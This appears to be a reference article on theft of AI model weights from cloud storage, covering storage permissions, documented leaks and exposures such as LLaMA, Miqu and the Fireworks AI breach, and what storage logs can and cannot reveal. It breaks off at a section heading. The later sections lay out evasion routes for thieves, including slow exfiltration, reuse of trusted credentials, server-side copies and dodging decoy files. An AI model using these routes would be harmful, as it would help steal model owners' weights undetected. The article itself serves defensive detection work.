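# Model weight theft from cloud storage: how stolen weights are detected and what counts as proof of impact in a security report

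## What model weights are, how the cloud stores them and who might steal them

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of the files that hold a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Companies spend heavily on training large models and usually store these files with a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model without the company's knowledge.

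Owners try to detect such copying from records of storage and network activity, or by recognising the stolen model when it appears elsewhere. A company may also employ or invite security testers to look for flaws in its systems. A tester who finds that outsiders could take the weights has to show how serious the flaw is, ideally without taking them. Detecting theft and showing how serious a flaw is both depend on what the files are and how a cloud service controls who may read them.

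### Weights and checkpoints

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers and a much shorter program that uses them. Training adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the model's output is good. The resulting numbers are called weights, or parameters. Anyone who has both the weights and the program has a complete copy of the model.

The number of parameters and the precision of each one determine the size of the files. Two bytes per parameter is a common choice, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up

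1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB).

Developers often store weights in fewer than two bytes per parameter. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's model card, *Kimi K3*. At two bytes each, they would fill 5.6 TB, but the published files total 1.56 TB, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The main reason is a 4-bit number format, which NVIDIA lists for the model's weights. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 TB, and the rest is probably overhead from the format plus some parts of the model stored at higher precision. File size is therefore a better basis for estimating how much data a thief would have to move than parameter count alone, which can mislead by a factor of three or four.

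During training, software saves the model's weights at intervals, in files called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint usually also contains the optimiser state, the running averages that the training algorithm needs in order to resume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the total for a model with 70 billion parameters at about 840 gigabytes (GB), or three numbers per parameter at four bytes each. A thief who only wants to use the model needs just the weights, which are at most a third of that total and would take 140 GB at two bytes per parameter.

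A checkpoint is usually split across multiple files. Large training runs write hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint, each holding part of the model or of the optimiser state, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025). Copying a whole model out of storage therefore usually takes many separate reads.

### Buckets, identities and keys

Cloud customers usually keep files of this size in object storage, such as Amazon S3 from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Working with objects in Amazon S3* defines an object as a file together with the metadata that describes it, and a bucket as a container for objects. A company might give each model its own bucket, with one object for every file of every checkpoint. Programs read an object by sending the service a request over a network.

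Whether the service grants the request depends on identities and permissions. An identity is an account that the cloud provider recognises, which may belong to an employee or to software such as a training job. A permission is a rule that allows an identity to perform an operation, such as reading, on a set of objects. AWS's *Sharing objects with presigned URLs* explains that only the owner can access S3 objects by default. Anyone else needs access that the owner, or someone acting for the owner, has set up.

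Software proves its identity with a credential. A common one is the access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* classes access keys as long-term credentials and recommends temporary ones instead. The risk is that a stranger who has copied an employee's key can send correctly signed requests, and the service cannot tell from the signature alone which of them sent a request.

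An owner can also share an object through a time-limited link, which AWS calls a presigned URL. The link carries the permissions of the identity that created it, and anyone who has it can use it repeatedly until it expires. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* gives a maximum life of seven days, or less if the credential used to create the link expires sooner. S3 checks the expiry time only when a request arrives, so a download that starts before the link expires can finish afterwards. With files of many gigabytes, the transfer could continue well past the expiry time.

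### Why encryption at rest does not stop a permitted reader

Encryption at rest means that the provider encrypts data before writing it to disk. S3 has done this automatically for every new object since January 2023, according to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*. This protects the data if somebody steals a disk, but it doesn't stop a reader with valid credentials and permission, because the service decrypts the object before sending it. AWS notes that such a reader accesses encrypted and unencrypted objects in the same way.

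Owners who want more control can encrypt objects under a key they manage in a separate key management service. According to AWS, S3 stores an encrypted data key with each of these objects. When someone requests the object, S3 sends the data key to the key management service, which decrypts it with the owner's master key and returns the decrypted key. S3 then uses that key to decrypt the object, deletes the key from memory and delivers the readable file.

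The person downloading never handles a key, but on AWS their identity needs permission to decrypt with the master key as well as permission to read the object. An outsider who can read the object because the bucket's permissions are too broad may still lack permission to decrypt it. An attacker with a training job's credentials will probably have both permissions, since the job needs them to load its own checkpoints.

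In Google Cloud, by contrast, the storage service has its own account, called a service agent, which has permission to decrypt the object and does so for anyone allowed to read it. Those users need no permission on the key, so disabling it cuts off everyone at once, but it can't be used to block individual users. The statement "the files were encrypted" in a security report is therefore little help in judging risk unless the reader knows which provider stored the files and which identities could use the key.

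### Theft as copying, and how distillation differs

A thief steals weights by copying them. The owner's files stay in place and the model keeps answering customers, so the owner sees no loss. The owner also can't recall the copy. Destroying the master key makes the objects in the bucket permanently unreadable, but it doesn't affect a copy downloaded through the service, which decrypts the objects before sending them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, counted at least one leak of a leading model that nobody could undo, and arguably a second.

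Model weights are attractive to thieves largely because running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A stolen copy also runs without the owner's monitoring or usage restrictions. The thief needs to know the model's architecture (its internal layout) as well, but RAND considers that harder to protect than the weights and thinks it can be inferred from their structure.

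These figures are for models from 2023. Hardware is also a bigger obstacle than the price per token suggests. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3, in the version for Dell customers, lists a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips as the compatible machine. A lone thief without such a server could still sell or publish the files.

Distillation is a way to obtain a model's abilities without accessing its stored files. The imitator sends the model a great many questions and trains a second model on the answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who want the actual weights, not a distilled copy, and observes that models distilled through queries typically perform significantly worse than the original. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and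 Z.AI of distilling American models through millions of exchanges (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*).

Distillation leaves traces in account and query records, while direct theft leaves them, if at all, in records of file reads and outgoing data. Unlike a stolen copy, which starts with the owner's exact weights, a distilled model learns its own. RAND still lists distillation as a way to steal weights, so a count of "weight theft" under its definition may include cases in which nobody copied a weight file.

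### RAND's account of the attackers

Much of this field's vocabulary comes from a 2024 RAND report based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. Several apply directly to cloud storage, including exposed credentials, incorrect configuration and extra copies of sensitive data with weaker protection. Extra copies are a particular concern for weights because a training run can produce many checkpoints.

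RAND also ranked attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and matched each rank with a security level.

| Security level | Attackers that a system at this level can likely thwart |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
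| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions |

Each level adds protective measures to those of the level below. SL1 already includes an access log. SL2 adds logging of all sensitive interactions and monitoring of copies of the weights across the organisation's network. At SL3, authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the storage system. The threat model does not include insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

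All of this rests on expert judgement. RAND scored the feasibility of each attack vector for each class of attacker from 1 to 5, and the scores are a rough centre of opinion because no one has measured success rates. The experts differed little over ordinary digital intrusions, such as theft from a misconfigured bucket or with a stolen access key. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains, human intelligence and what the most capable states can do. RAND also cautions that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an assessor's finding that a company falls short of SL3 describes a risk rather than a breach of any rule.

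RAND has since extended the scheme from weights to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) lists 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and proposes five "insight security levels". Its central recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and systems hold a complete insight. Such knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and it generally has no single location. Weights are much easier to watch because they are large files in places the owner can list. RAND assumed in 2024 that their size would make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

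### Exposure, access, exfiltration and harm

An incident involving weights can stop at any of four points:

- **Exposure** is a state in which someone who should not be able to read the weights could read them.
- **Access** is an actual read of some part of the stored files by someone not entitled to it.
- **Exfiltration** is the transfer of a copy of the weights out of the owner's control.
- **Harm** is a loss or injury that follows from the copy, such as a rival's use of it, its publication or its misuse.

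Each calls for its own evidence, and a security report that proves one has not thereby proved the next.

Suppose a company stores a 2 TB model as 400 objects of 5 GB each and forgets to cancel a contractor's access key when the contract ends. This is exposure, which lasts as long as the key works, even if the contractor never uses it. If the contractor uses the key to read only the first kilobyte of one object, that is access, but nobody can run a model from a kilobyte, and no copy of the weights has left the company's control. If the contractor downloads all 400 objects to a drive at home, that is exfiltration, even if nobody uses the model for years. Harm begins if the contractor sells the drive to a competitor who uses the model, or posts the files online for others to misuse.

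The sequence fits outsiders better than insiders. An employee whose job includes reading the weights can steal a copy without any prior exposure or unauthorised access, so an owner who looks only for unauthorised access will miss the theft.

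## How stored weights become exposed

Most of the faults that expose weights are as ordinary as the contractor's forgotten key in the example above. A link can share more than its creator intended, software can have permissions it never needs, and a cloud platform can fail to isolate its customers from one another. People who hold a copy legitimately can also leak the weights, even when the storage has no fault.

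Few documented cases involve the complete weights of a valuable model. Many involve other data, such as chat logs, training data or passwords. These cases are still relevant because a storage service applies the same kind of permissions to a checkpoint as to any other file.

### Leaked keys and over-broad links

An employee may paste a key or a shared link into public code by mistake, or an attacker may break into a supplier that holds one. The damage depends on which files the key or link gives access to, what it lets people do with them and how long it stays valid.

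In June 2023, the security company Wiz found a Microsoft download link that was too permissive in its scope, permissions and expiry date. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that a Microsoft research team had published image recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a link for downloading them from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which works much like an AWS presigned URL. The token should have covered only the models, but it opened the whole storage account, including 38 TB of private data, and let visitors change and delete files. The link first appeared in July 2020, and in October 2021 its expiry date was extended to 2051.

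The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Wiz published a redacted conversation, so it must have opened at least some of the data as well as finding it exposed. Wiz did not report downloading the full 38 TB.

The models in the account were already free to download, so tampering was a greater danger than theft. Their file format can carry program code, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in models that other people were going to run. If the team had kept an unreleased model in the same account, the link would have exposed that too. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything an organisation shares with outsiders.

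Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the incident had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It also said that its scanning system had detected the link earlier, but that the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft fixed that problem and expanded its GitHub scanning to cover any SAS token with excessive permissions or too long a lifetime. It now recommends a lifetime of an hour or less.

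Those changes make a leaked link easier to find, but they don't remove the underlying weakness. Wiz pointed out in 2023 that Azure didn't record the creation of account-level tokens, so administrators had no list to check and the storage account still looked private. Cancelling one meant replacing the key that had signed it, which also disabled every other token signed with that key.

Similar storage faults have continued. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that AI company 302.ai's storage bucket exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody confirmed any malicious access, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026).

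On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the attacker had reached keys that customers had stored with Fireworks for evaluation jobs. Fireworks initially reported no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November it announced that, for a limited set of accounts, the attacker had also reached datasets and "incomplete model weights".

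A second intrusion at Fireworks AI, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

"Incomplete model weights" could mean either some of the files of a finished model, which would probably be useless without the rest, or a full checkpoint saved before training ended, which a thief could run. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language report, uses a term closer to "unfinished". That fits the second meaning better, but it may only reflect the translation.

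The attackers may not have been looking for weights. Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell stolen access to large language models and leave the victim to pay. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's incident responders have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. A criminal without expensive hardware can probably make money more easily from a working key than from a set of weights.

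The damage may have spread through keys that customers had given to Fireworks. The coding company Cursor traced its incident to a key it had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to a bucket of records from Cursor's coding agent, and credentials in those records led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours. Uber reported that an attacker had used a vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion led to all of these incidents.

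Fireworks has since replaced the affected credentials, removed excess permissions and tightened its network, according to 杨. As of mid-November it had not explained how the attacker got the first credentials, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has fixed the original weakness.

### Service identities with too much permission

A training job might need to read only one dataset and write one set of checkpoints, but the identity it runs under may be able to read every bucket in the project, often because the platform's default settings allow it. Anyone who can run code under that identity can then read those buckets too. An owner who reviews only which employees can read the weights will miss this access.

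Palo Alto Networks' *ModeLeak* describes two flaws of this type in Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models. The first affected custom jobs, programs that customers run as part of training. A user needed only permission to create a job, which then ran under a Google-managed identity that could read, create and delete storage buckets throughout the customer's project.

The second flaw involved the software that comes with a model on Vertex AI and runs when a customer deploys it. The researchers deployed a model with altered software, which ran under an identity with read-only access. That access was enough to copy the files of every other model deployed in the project, including adapters, the small sets of extra weights produced by further training (fine-tuning) a large language model on a customer's own data.

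Google's control panel did not let users export these fine-tuned language models, but the service identity could read the adapters directly from storage, and the researchers used it to copy them. A disabled export button is therefore weak evidence that weights can't be copied out.

This is the only research case here in which anyone reported copying non-public models, and those models came from the researchers' own test project. The researchers showed that the route worked from start to finish without taking anyone else's model. They also downloaded some internal Google software that their original account had no permission to read, but they did not describe it as containing weights. An adapter is not a complete model, so a thief would normally also need the underlying language model to use it. However, Palo Alto Networks warns that an adapter can reveal sensitive information from the tuning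 data.

Google fixed both flaws. Palo Alto Networks recommends that companies keep test systems separate from live ones and let very few people deploy models in projects that hold sensitive ones. Both measures would limit the damage from similar flaws on other platforms.

### Failed separation between customers

Many companies rent space on platforms that run models for thousands of customers on shared machines. The platform has to stop each customer's programs from reaching other customers' files. This is hard for AI platforms because customers upload models, and some model formats can carry code that runs when the platform loads the file.

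In 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The model was in a format called pickle, which can carry code, and its code ran on Hugging Face's shared servers. The researchers then gained the privileges of one of the underlying machines, listed the other programs running in the same group of machines and retrieved credentials that would have let them go further. They also found that a shared store of software packages let one customer read and overwrite other customers' packages.

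Wiz wrote that it "could gain" access to other customers' models, and The Information reported that the researchers could access and edit private models. Both accounts describe what the researchers could do, and Wiz did not report opening any customer's model. In this report's terms, the credentials were accessed, but the models were only exposed.

Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues related to the research. It still accepts pickle files because many developers use them, but it scans them, labels dangerous ones and promotes Safetensors, a safer format. It has also more strictly separated the areas where models run. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports a later intrusion, in July 2026, that reached internal datasets and credentials.

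Wiz found a similar problem in SAP AI Core, SAP's service for training and running AI models. *SAPwned* describes how Wiz's researchers used an ordinary customer account to get past the network restrictions around their own program. Several internal services required no password, apparently because SAP treated anything on the internal network as trustworthy. The researchers used one of these services to gain administrator rights over the whole group of machines. An attacker with those rights could have stolen other customers' models, datasets and code.

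The summary at the top of Wiz's report describes "gaining access to customers' private files" and to their cloud credentials. The detailed account is narrower. The researchers listed folders of code and training data sorted by customer, and they displayed keys from their own account to prove they could retrieve such keys. They also obtained some of SAP's internal credentials. Wiz states that the research compromised no customer data. In the summary, "access" seems to mean that the researchers could read the files, which is closer to what this reference calls exposure. A reader of the summary alone could easily conclude that Wiz had looked through customers' models.

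SAP's repairs took nearly four months. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP released a first fix on 16 February. Within two weeks Wiz had bypassed that fix using two new flaws, and SAP completed its fixes on 15 May. Model owners should therefore ask whether anyone has tested a platform's fix.

### Insiders and partners with legitimate copies

In each of the two best-known leaks of complete weights, the owner had given copies to outsiders and could not control what happened next. Neither leak depended on a flaw in cloud storage.

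Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers in early 2023. Soon after Meta began taking applications, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a DeepLearning.AI article. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass it on to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, all 118 billion would take up about 236 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

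Fortune (2023) reported that the LLaMA leak had been described as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had reached the public. Meta lost control over who could use the model, which anyone could now download, alter and use for any purpose. The early coverage reported no financial loss or specific misuse, and Meta said it would continue its open research practices.

A model called Miqu appeared on 4chan in January 2024. According to VentureBeat, some users suspected that the French company Mistral had covertly leaked it. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, in a post that Dataconomy reproduced. Researchers have since statistically compared Miqu's weights with those of other models to examine its origin.

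Mensch described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 and had distributed "quite openly". The leaked version was quantised, so it stored each weight with fewer bits. Mistral had an obvious reason to play down the leak, and early tests suggest the model was still valuable. The Decoder reported that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest freely available model, in most of these tests.

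Neither owner had a flaw to repair after the leak. An owner can share weights with fewer partners, or let partners use a model without receiving its files. Once an employee or partner has a copy, the main safeguards are contracts, trust and the risk of being identified. Mistral had watermarked the version that leaked, which may have made identification more likely.

### How far each case went

The table applies four questions to every case. "Outsiders" includes researchers, attackers and partners who went beyond what the owner had allowed.

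| Case | What could outsiders reach? | What did they read? | Did a copy leave? | Did anyone show harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage link (2023) | 38 TB of private data, plus models already free to download | Some files from employees' backups | No bulk copy reported | No |
| 302.ai bucket (2026) | 17.6 million files, including chat logs | Enough for Cybernews to identify the contents | None confirmed | No |
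| Fireworks AI (2026) | At least what the attackers read | Customers' keys, datasets and incomplete weights, from a limited set of accounts | Yes for some data, according to press reports; unclear for weights | Yes from other data, if the customers' incidents are connected; none from weights |
| Vertex AI | All models deployed in a customer's project | The researchers' own test models, and some internal Google software | Yes, but only of the researchers' own models and the Google software | No |
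| Hugging Face (2024) | Other customers' private models, according to Wiz | Credentials and lists of running programs | No copy of a customer's model reported | No |
| SAP AI Core (2024) | Customers' models, datasets, code and cloud keys | File lists, SAP's internal credentials and the researchers' own keys | No copy of a customer's model reported | No |
| LLaMA (2023) | Complete weights, given to approved researchers | Complete weights | Yes | Yes, publication; no measured loss |
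| Miqu (2024) | Complete weights, given to an early customer | Complete weights | Yes | Yes, publication; no measured loss |

In the five research cases, no researchers reported taking another organisation's weights. Four of the cases stopped at exposure or limited access. In the fifth, the Vertex AI case, the researchers copied whole models, but the models were their own. Both confirmed losses of complete weights came from people who had received the weights with the owner's permission, or from someone close to those people. The attack on Fireworks is the only one in the table by an outsider, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether a usable model left the company's systems.

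### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

Research cases that end without a stolen model mostly reflect how the researchers behaved. A criminal with the same access might have taken everything, so these cases don't show that outsiders rarely steal weights. Researchers have good reasons to stop early, and some companies require it. After Trend Micro investigated other over-broad links to Microsoft storage, Microsoft warned that using tokens to reach other people's data breaks the rules of its Azure bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. It told researchers they could simply report a suspicious token.

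Research reports also contain little information about earlier access by others. The Microsoft link was public for almost three years before Wiz reported it, and neither company stated whether anyone else had used it. The finding that the incident put no customers at risk does not show that the link went unused, because the private data belonged to Microsoft and its employees.

Wiz and Palo Alto Networks sell cloud security products and promote them in the same reports that describe the flaws, so they have a reason to stress the worst that could have happened. The affected companies have a reason to play down the risk. Where the two sides agree, as Wiz and SAP do about the existence of the flaws and their repair, the account is fairly reliable. Claims about potential damage or the absence of risk deserve more caution.

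Victims of real theft may not disclose it, or may never notice the intrusion and so never investigate. Even while actively investigating, Fireworks took about a month to go from reporting no evidence of access to customers' models to reporting that the attacker had reached incomplete weights. Notion, a Fireworks customer, first heard from the company on 2 November but learned only on 6 November that attackers might have accessed customer data, according to Greig.

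The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became public because somebody posted the files. A competitor or an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, so the theft would probably never appear in a table like this one. The cases are good evidence of which faults occur, but they cannot show how often thieves exploit them.

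## What storage logs reveal about copying, and what they miss

The most direct trace of someone copying model weights from cloud storage is the provider's log of who read the files. A good read log records which files an intruder requested, when, and how much data the service sent. Many owners have no such log because the large providers don't record reads by default. Even in a good log, a thief's reads can look like ordinary work if the thief uses a trusted identity.

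### One read of one object

The model in the earlier example takes up 2 TB, in 400 objects of 5 GB each. When a program reads an object, the storage service checks the request and sends the object. If the owner has turned on read logging, the service also writes a log entry. Entries vary by provider, but a typical one has the fields below (the values are invented).

| Field | Example | What it leaves open |
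|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 UTC | Whether the transfer finished, and when |
| Identity | The role "model-serving", with the identifier of its access key | Who was actually using the key |
| Source address | 203.0.113.40 | Whether that machine only relayed the data elsewhere |
| Operation and object | Read of file 1 of 400 | Why the program wanted the file |
| Result | Success | What the recipient did with the file |
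| Bytes sent | 5,000,000,000 | Whether the recipient kept a copy |

The number of bytes matters because a successful read can be tiny. The contractor who read only the first kilobyte of one object would leave an entry much like this one, except for the last line. The number of entries is a poor measure of how much was copied, because download programs often fetch a large file in pieces. If a program requests each 5 GB file in 50 pieces, copying the model produces 20,000 entries instead of 400. An investigator should count distinct files and add up the bytes.

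Shared links make the identity field harder to interpret. When a stranger downloads a file through a presigned URL, the log records the identity of the link's creator. The source address may then be the only sign that something is wrong.

A log entry showing that an unauthorized person successfully read the file is good evidence of access. To establish exfiltration, the owner also needs to confirm that the data went to an address outside the company's control, usually by comparing it with a list of the company's own addresses. Storage logs contain no information about harm because they record nothing after the service sends the data.

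### Which reads the providers record

AWS customers can use CloudTrail to record activity in their accounts. CloudTrail treats reads of S3 objects as data events, meaning operations on individual stored objects. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, these events are often high-volume, and CloudTrail doesn't log them by default and charges extra to do so. A company that has never changed this setting may have a full record of who created or reconfigured its buckets but no CloudTrail record of who downloaded the files inside.

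AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail* explains that even with the setting on, the Event history page never displays data events such as reads, so customers have to query the stored logs. An administrator who checks only that page after a suspected theft will find no downloads, even if there were some.

The owner also has to choose the right events to log. AWS's *WKLD.07*, a guide to logging for buckets with sensitive data, describes how to select reads, writes or both for each bucket. An owner who logs only writes could catch someone tampering with a model but would miss someone copying it. CloudTrail also has separate categories for ordinary buckets, "directory buckets" and reads of disk snapshots, which are saved copies of a machine's disk. An owner who logs only ordinary buckets could miss someone reading a checkpoint from a snapshot.

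Google and Microsoft also leave the logging of reads off by default. On Google Cloud, the owner has to turn on Data Access audit logs for the storage service. On Azure, the owner has to create a diagnostic setting before the platform collects logs of reads from blob storage, its equivalent of S3. Even when turned on, Google's audit logs omit reads of objects that the owner has opened to the public. Anyone investigating an accidental exposure would need Google's separate usage logs, which the owner must have turned on in advance.

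Logs take time to arrive. CloudTrail typically delivers entries within about five minutes, but AWS doesn't guarantee this. AWS delivers S3's older server access logs on a best-effort basis, often hours later and occasionally with entries missing. Google produces its usage logs hourly. Azure's newer logs usually appear within minutes, while Microsoft describes its older storage logging as best-effort too. A slow log can still be excellent evidence after the event, but it is little use for stopping a download in progress. Where delivery is best-effort, a missing entry is weak evidence that nobody read the file.

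Owners probably leave read logging off mainly because of its cost, since a busy training system may read its files millions of times a day. AWS customers can reduce the bill by using filters to log only particular objects, identities or operations. An owner could log every read of the buckets that hold finished models and skip the buckets that hold public training data.

How long an owner keeps logs also matters. An owner who deletes read logs after 90 days could not tell who had used a link like Microsoft's during most of the nearly three years it was public.

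### Key-use logs as a second witness

Owners who encrypt objects under their own key can get a second record of each read, because S3 has to ask the key management service to decrypt the data key. CloudTrail logs these decryption requests by default, but not the reads themselves. An owner who never turned on data events may still be able to see that an unfamiliar identity used the key, and when. In the basic configuration, the entry also identifies the object.

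The key log is less complete than a read log. It doesn't show how many bytes the service sent, so a one-kilobyte read looks the same as a 5 GB read. Many customers also turn on S3 Bucket Keys to save money, which lets S3 reuse a temporary key for many objects. This can reduce 400 decryption requests to a few, and the log entries then show the bucket rather than the individual files. In Google Cloud, the log of key use shows the storage service's own account rather than the person who requested the file.

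The two logs are most useful together. If the key log contains requests with no counterpart in the read log, the owner should ask whether read logging was off or someone deleted entries. But neither log on its own helps detect stolen credentials, because both record the identity of the account the thief used.

### Decoy objects

A decoy is an object that looks valuable but no legitimate process has reason to read. An owner might place a file with the name of an unreleased model next to the real checkpoints, fill it with random numbers and set an alert for any read. The alert doesn't depend on a baseline of normal behaviour, so it works from the first day, even against an identity that routinely reads real model files.

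Decoys work best against thieves who copy everything. Many download tools fetch a bucket's objects in alphabetical order, so a decoy whose name comes first may trigger an alert within seconds of the download starting, plus any logging delay. Decoys are also cheap to monitor because the owner can filter the log to a single object.

A thief can avoid the decoy by downloading only the files listed in the index that normally comes with a large checkpoint. An employee who works with the checkpoints every day may know which files are real without the index. The decoy can also cause false alarms, because backup programs and security scanners tend to read every object they can find. The owner has to exclude those programs from the alert, so a thief who steals the backup program's credentials won't trigger it.

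### Copying 400 files

Suppose a company runs its 2 TB model on a group of inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. Each server reads all 400 files when it starts, using an identity called the serving role, and the company starts about 20 servers a day. One night an identity that has never touched the model reads the full set once. The log would show something like this:

| Signal | Serving role | Unfamiliar identity |
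|---|---|---|
| History of the identity | Reads model files every day | No earlier reads of model files |
| Destination | Inference servers in the company's cloud network | An address outside the company |
| Distinct files | 400, the whole model | 400, the whole model |
| Bytes | 40 TB a day, from 20 complete reads | 2 TB, from one complete read |

The volume of data is a bad signal by itself. The theft raises the day's total from 40 TB to 42 TB, and starting one extra server would cause the same 5 percent increase. An alert for any identity that reads the whole model would catch the thief but would also go off 20 times a day for the serving role. The combination of a new identity, an outside destination and a complete set of files distinguishes the theft from the serving role's reads.

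Each signal covers a weakness in another. If an employee lists the bucket and reads a kilobyte of every file, the logs will show 400 distinct files read but less than half a megabyte transferred. A thief using the serving role's credentials will have a familiar identity, but the requests will come from an unfamiliar address unless the thief also controls one of the servers. A thief could also take four files a day for 100 days and never exceed 20 GB in one day. To catch that, the owner has to keep a running list of which files each identity has read over several months.

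Speed is the other difficulty. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the whole copy takes

2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

or just under 27 minutes. An alert that runs once an hour can easily miss the entire transfer. If the thief starts right after one check, the copy is complete more than half an hour before the next. There is a little under an even chance that a check falls somewhere within the 27 minutes, but the most recent entries may not have arrived yet, and somebody still has to read the alert and act on it.

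At this speed each file takes four seconds. If the log arrives after five minutes and an automatic rule disables the identity one minute later, the thief will have copied about 90 files, or 450 GB. That is a serious loss of data but probably not a usable model. If a person needs 20 more minutes to investigate before cutting off access, the thief will have copied almost everything. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the copying, but for storage logs to stop a theft, the response has to be automatic. However, a rule that mistakes a new deployment for a theft could shut down the company's service.

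### A commercial detection rule

Palo Alto Networks sells a rule that resembles part of this example. *Suspicious ML Model Download* describes an alert for when an identity that doesn't usually handle model files reads one from cloud storage. The rule uses audit logs from AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. After a 30-day training period to establish normal activity, a single read is enough to trigger it.

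The default severity is "Informational". Most such reads are probably innocent, though one could be the start of a very expensive theft. An innocent read may come from a new employee, a renamed training job, or a researcher looking at an old checkpoint. A variation of the rule raises the severity to "Medium" when an identity with no recent history of using model files makes its first download. The unfamiliar identity in the example fits this description, so the company could get a medium alert at the first of the 400 files.

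The rule works only if the company logged the read. If an AWS customer connects the product without turning on data events, the rule has no reads to examine. Palo Alto Networks also lists a five-day deduplication period, which should prevent 400 reads from producing 400 alerts. As a result, a thief who copies the whole model may generate the same single alert as an engineer who opens one file.

The documentation suggests that an investigator find out which model the identity accessed and check whether a trusted source ran the command. Both steps are sensible, but neither establishes how much the identity copied. To find that out, the investigator would have to add up the files and bytes in the log. The rule classes the behaviour as "collection", a term from MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques for gathering data before taking it away. An alert of this kind is therefore evidence of access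 but does not prove exfiltration.

### Where the logs fall short

The simplest problem is a missing log. The owner may never have turned logging on, may have recorded the wrong type of event, or may have deleted the log to save money. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to disable logging or erase entries. Owners can make this harder by sending logs to a separate account, where the main system's administrators can't change them. A sudden gap in the log is also a warning sign if someone checks for gaps.

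When a thief uses stolen credentials, the log entries exist but look normal, as in the Uber case above. A thief who runs code on an inference server can even use the serving role from an address the company expects. In the 400-file example, three of the four signals would then match a routine server start. The fourth, the byte count, would show only one extra complete read in the daily total.

A thief may not need to read the weights from storage. Every inference server already holds a copy, so someone who controls a server can take the weights from its disk or memory. The storage log would then show only the ordinary read from when the server started.

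Copies made inside the provider's network can also go unnoticed. A storage service can copy an object directly from one bucket to another, including a bucket that belongs to a different customer, without the data passing through the owner's machines or internet connection. The thief can then download the files from the second bucket, and the log of that download belongs to the thief. The owner's storage log may still record the original copy, but a rule that flags only downloads to outside addresses would miss it. A thief can similarly share a disk snapshot with another account and read its contents there. Owners should therefore treat a copy to an unknown account as seriously as a download.

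### How Hugging Face bounded its losses in July 2026

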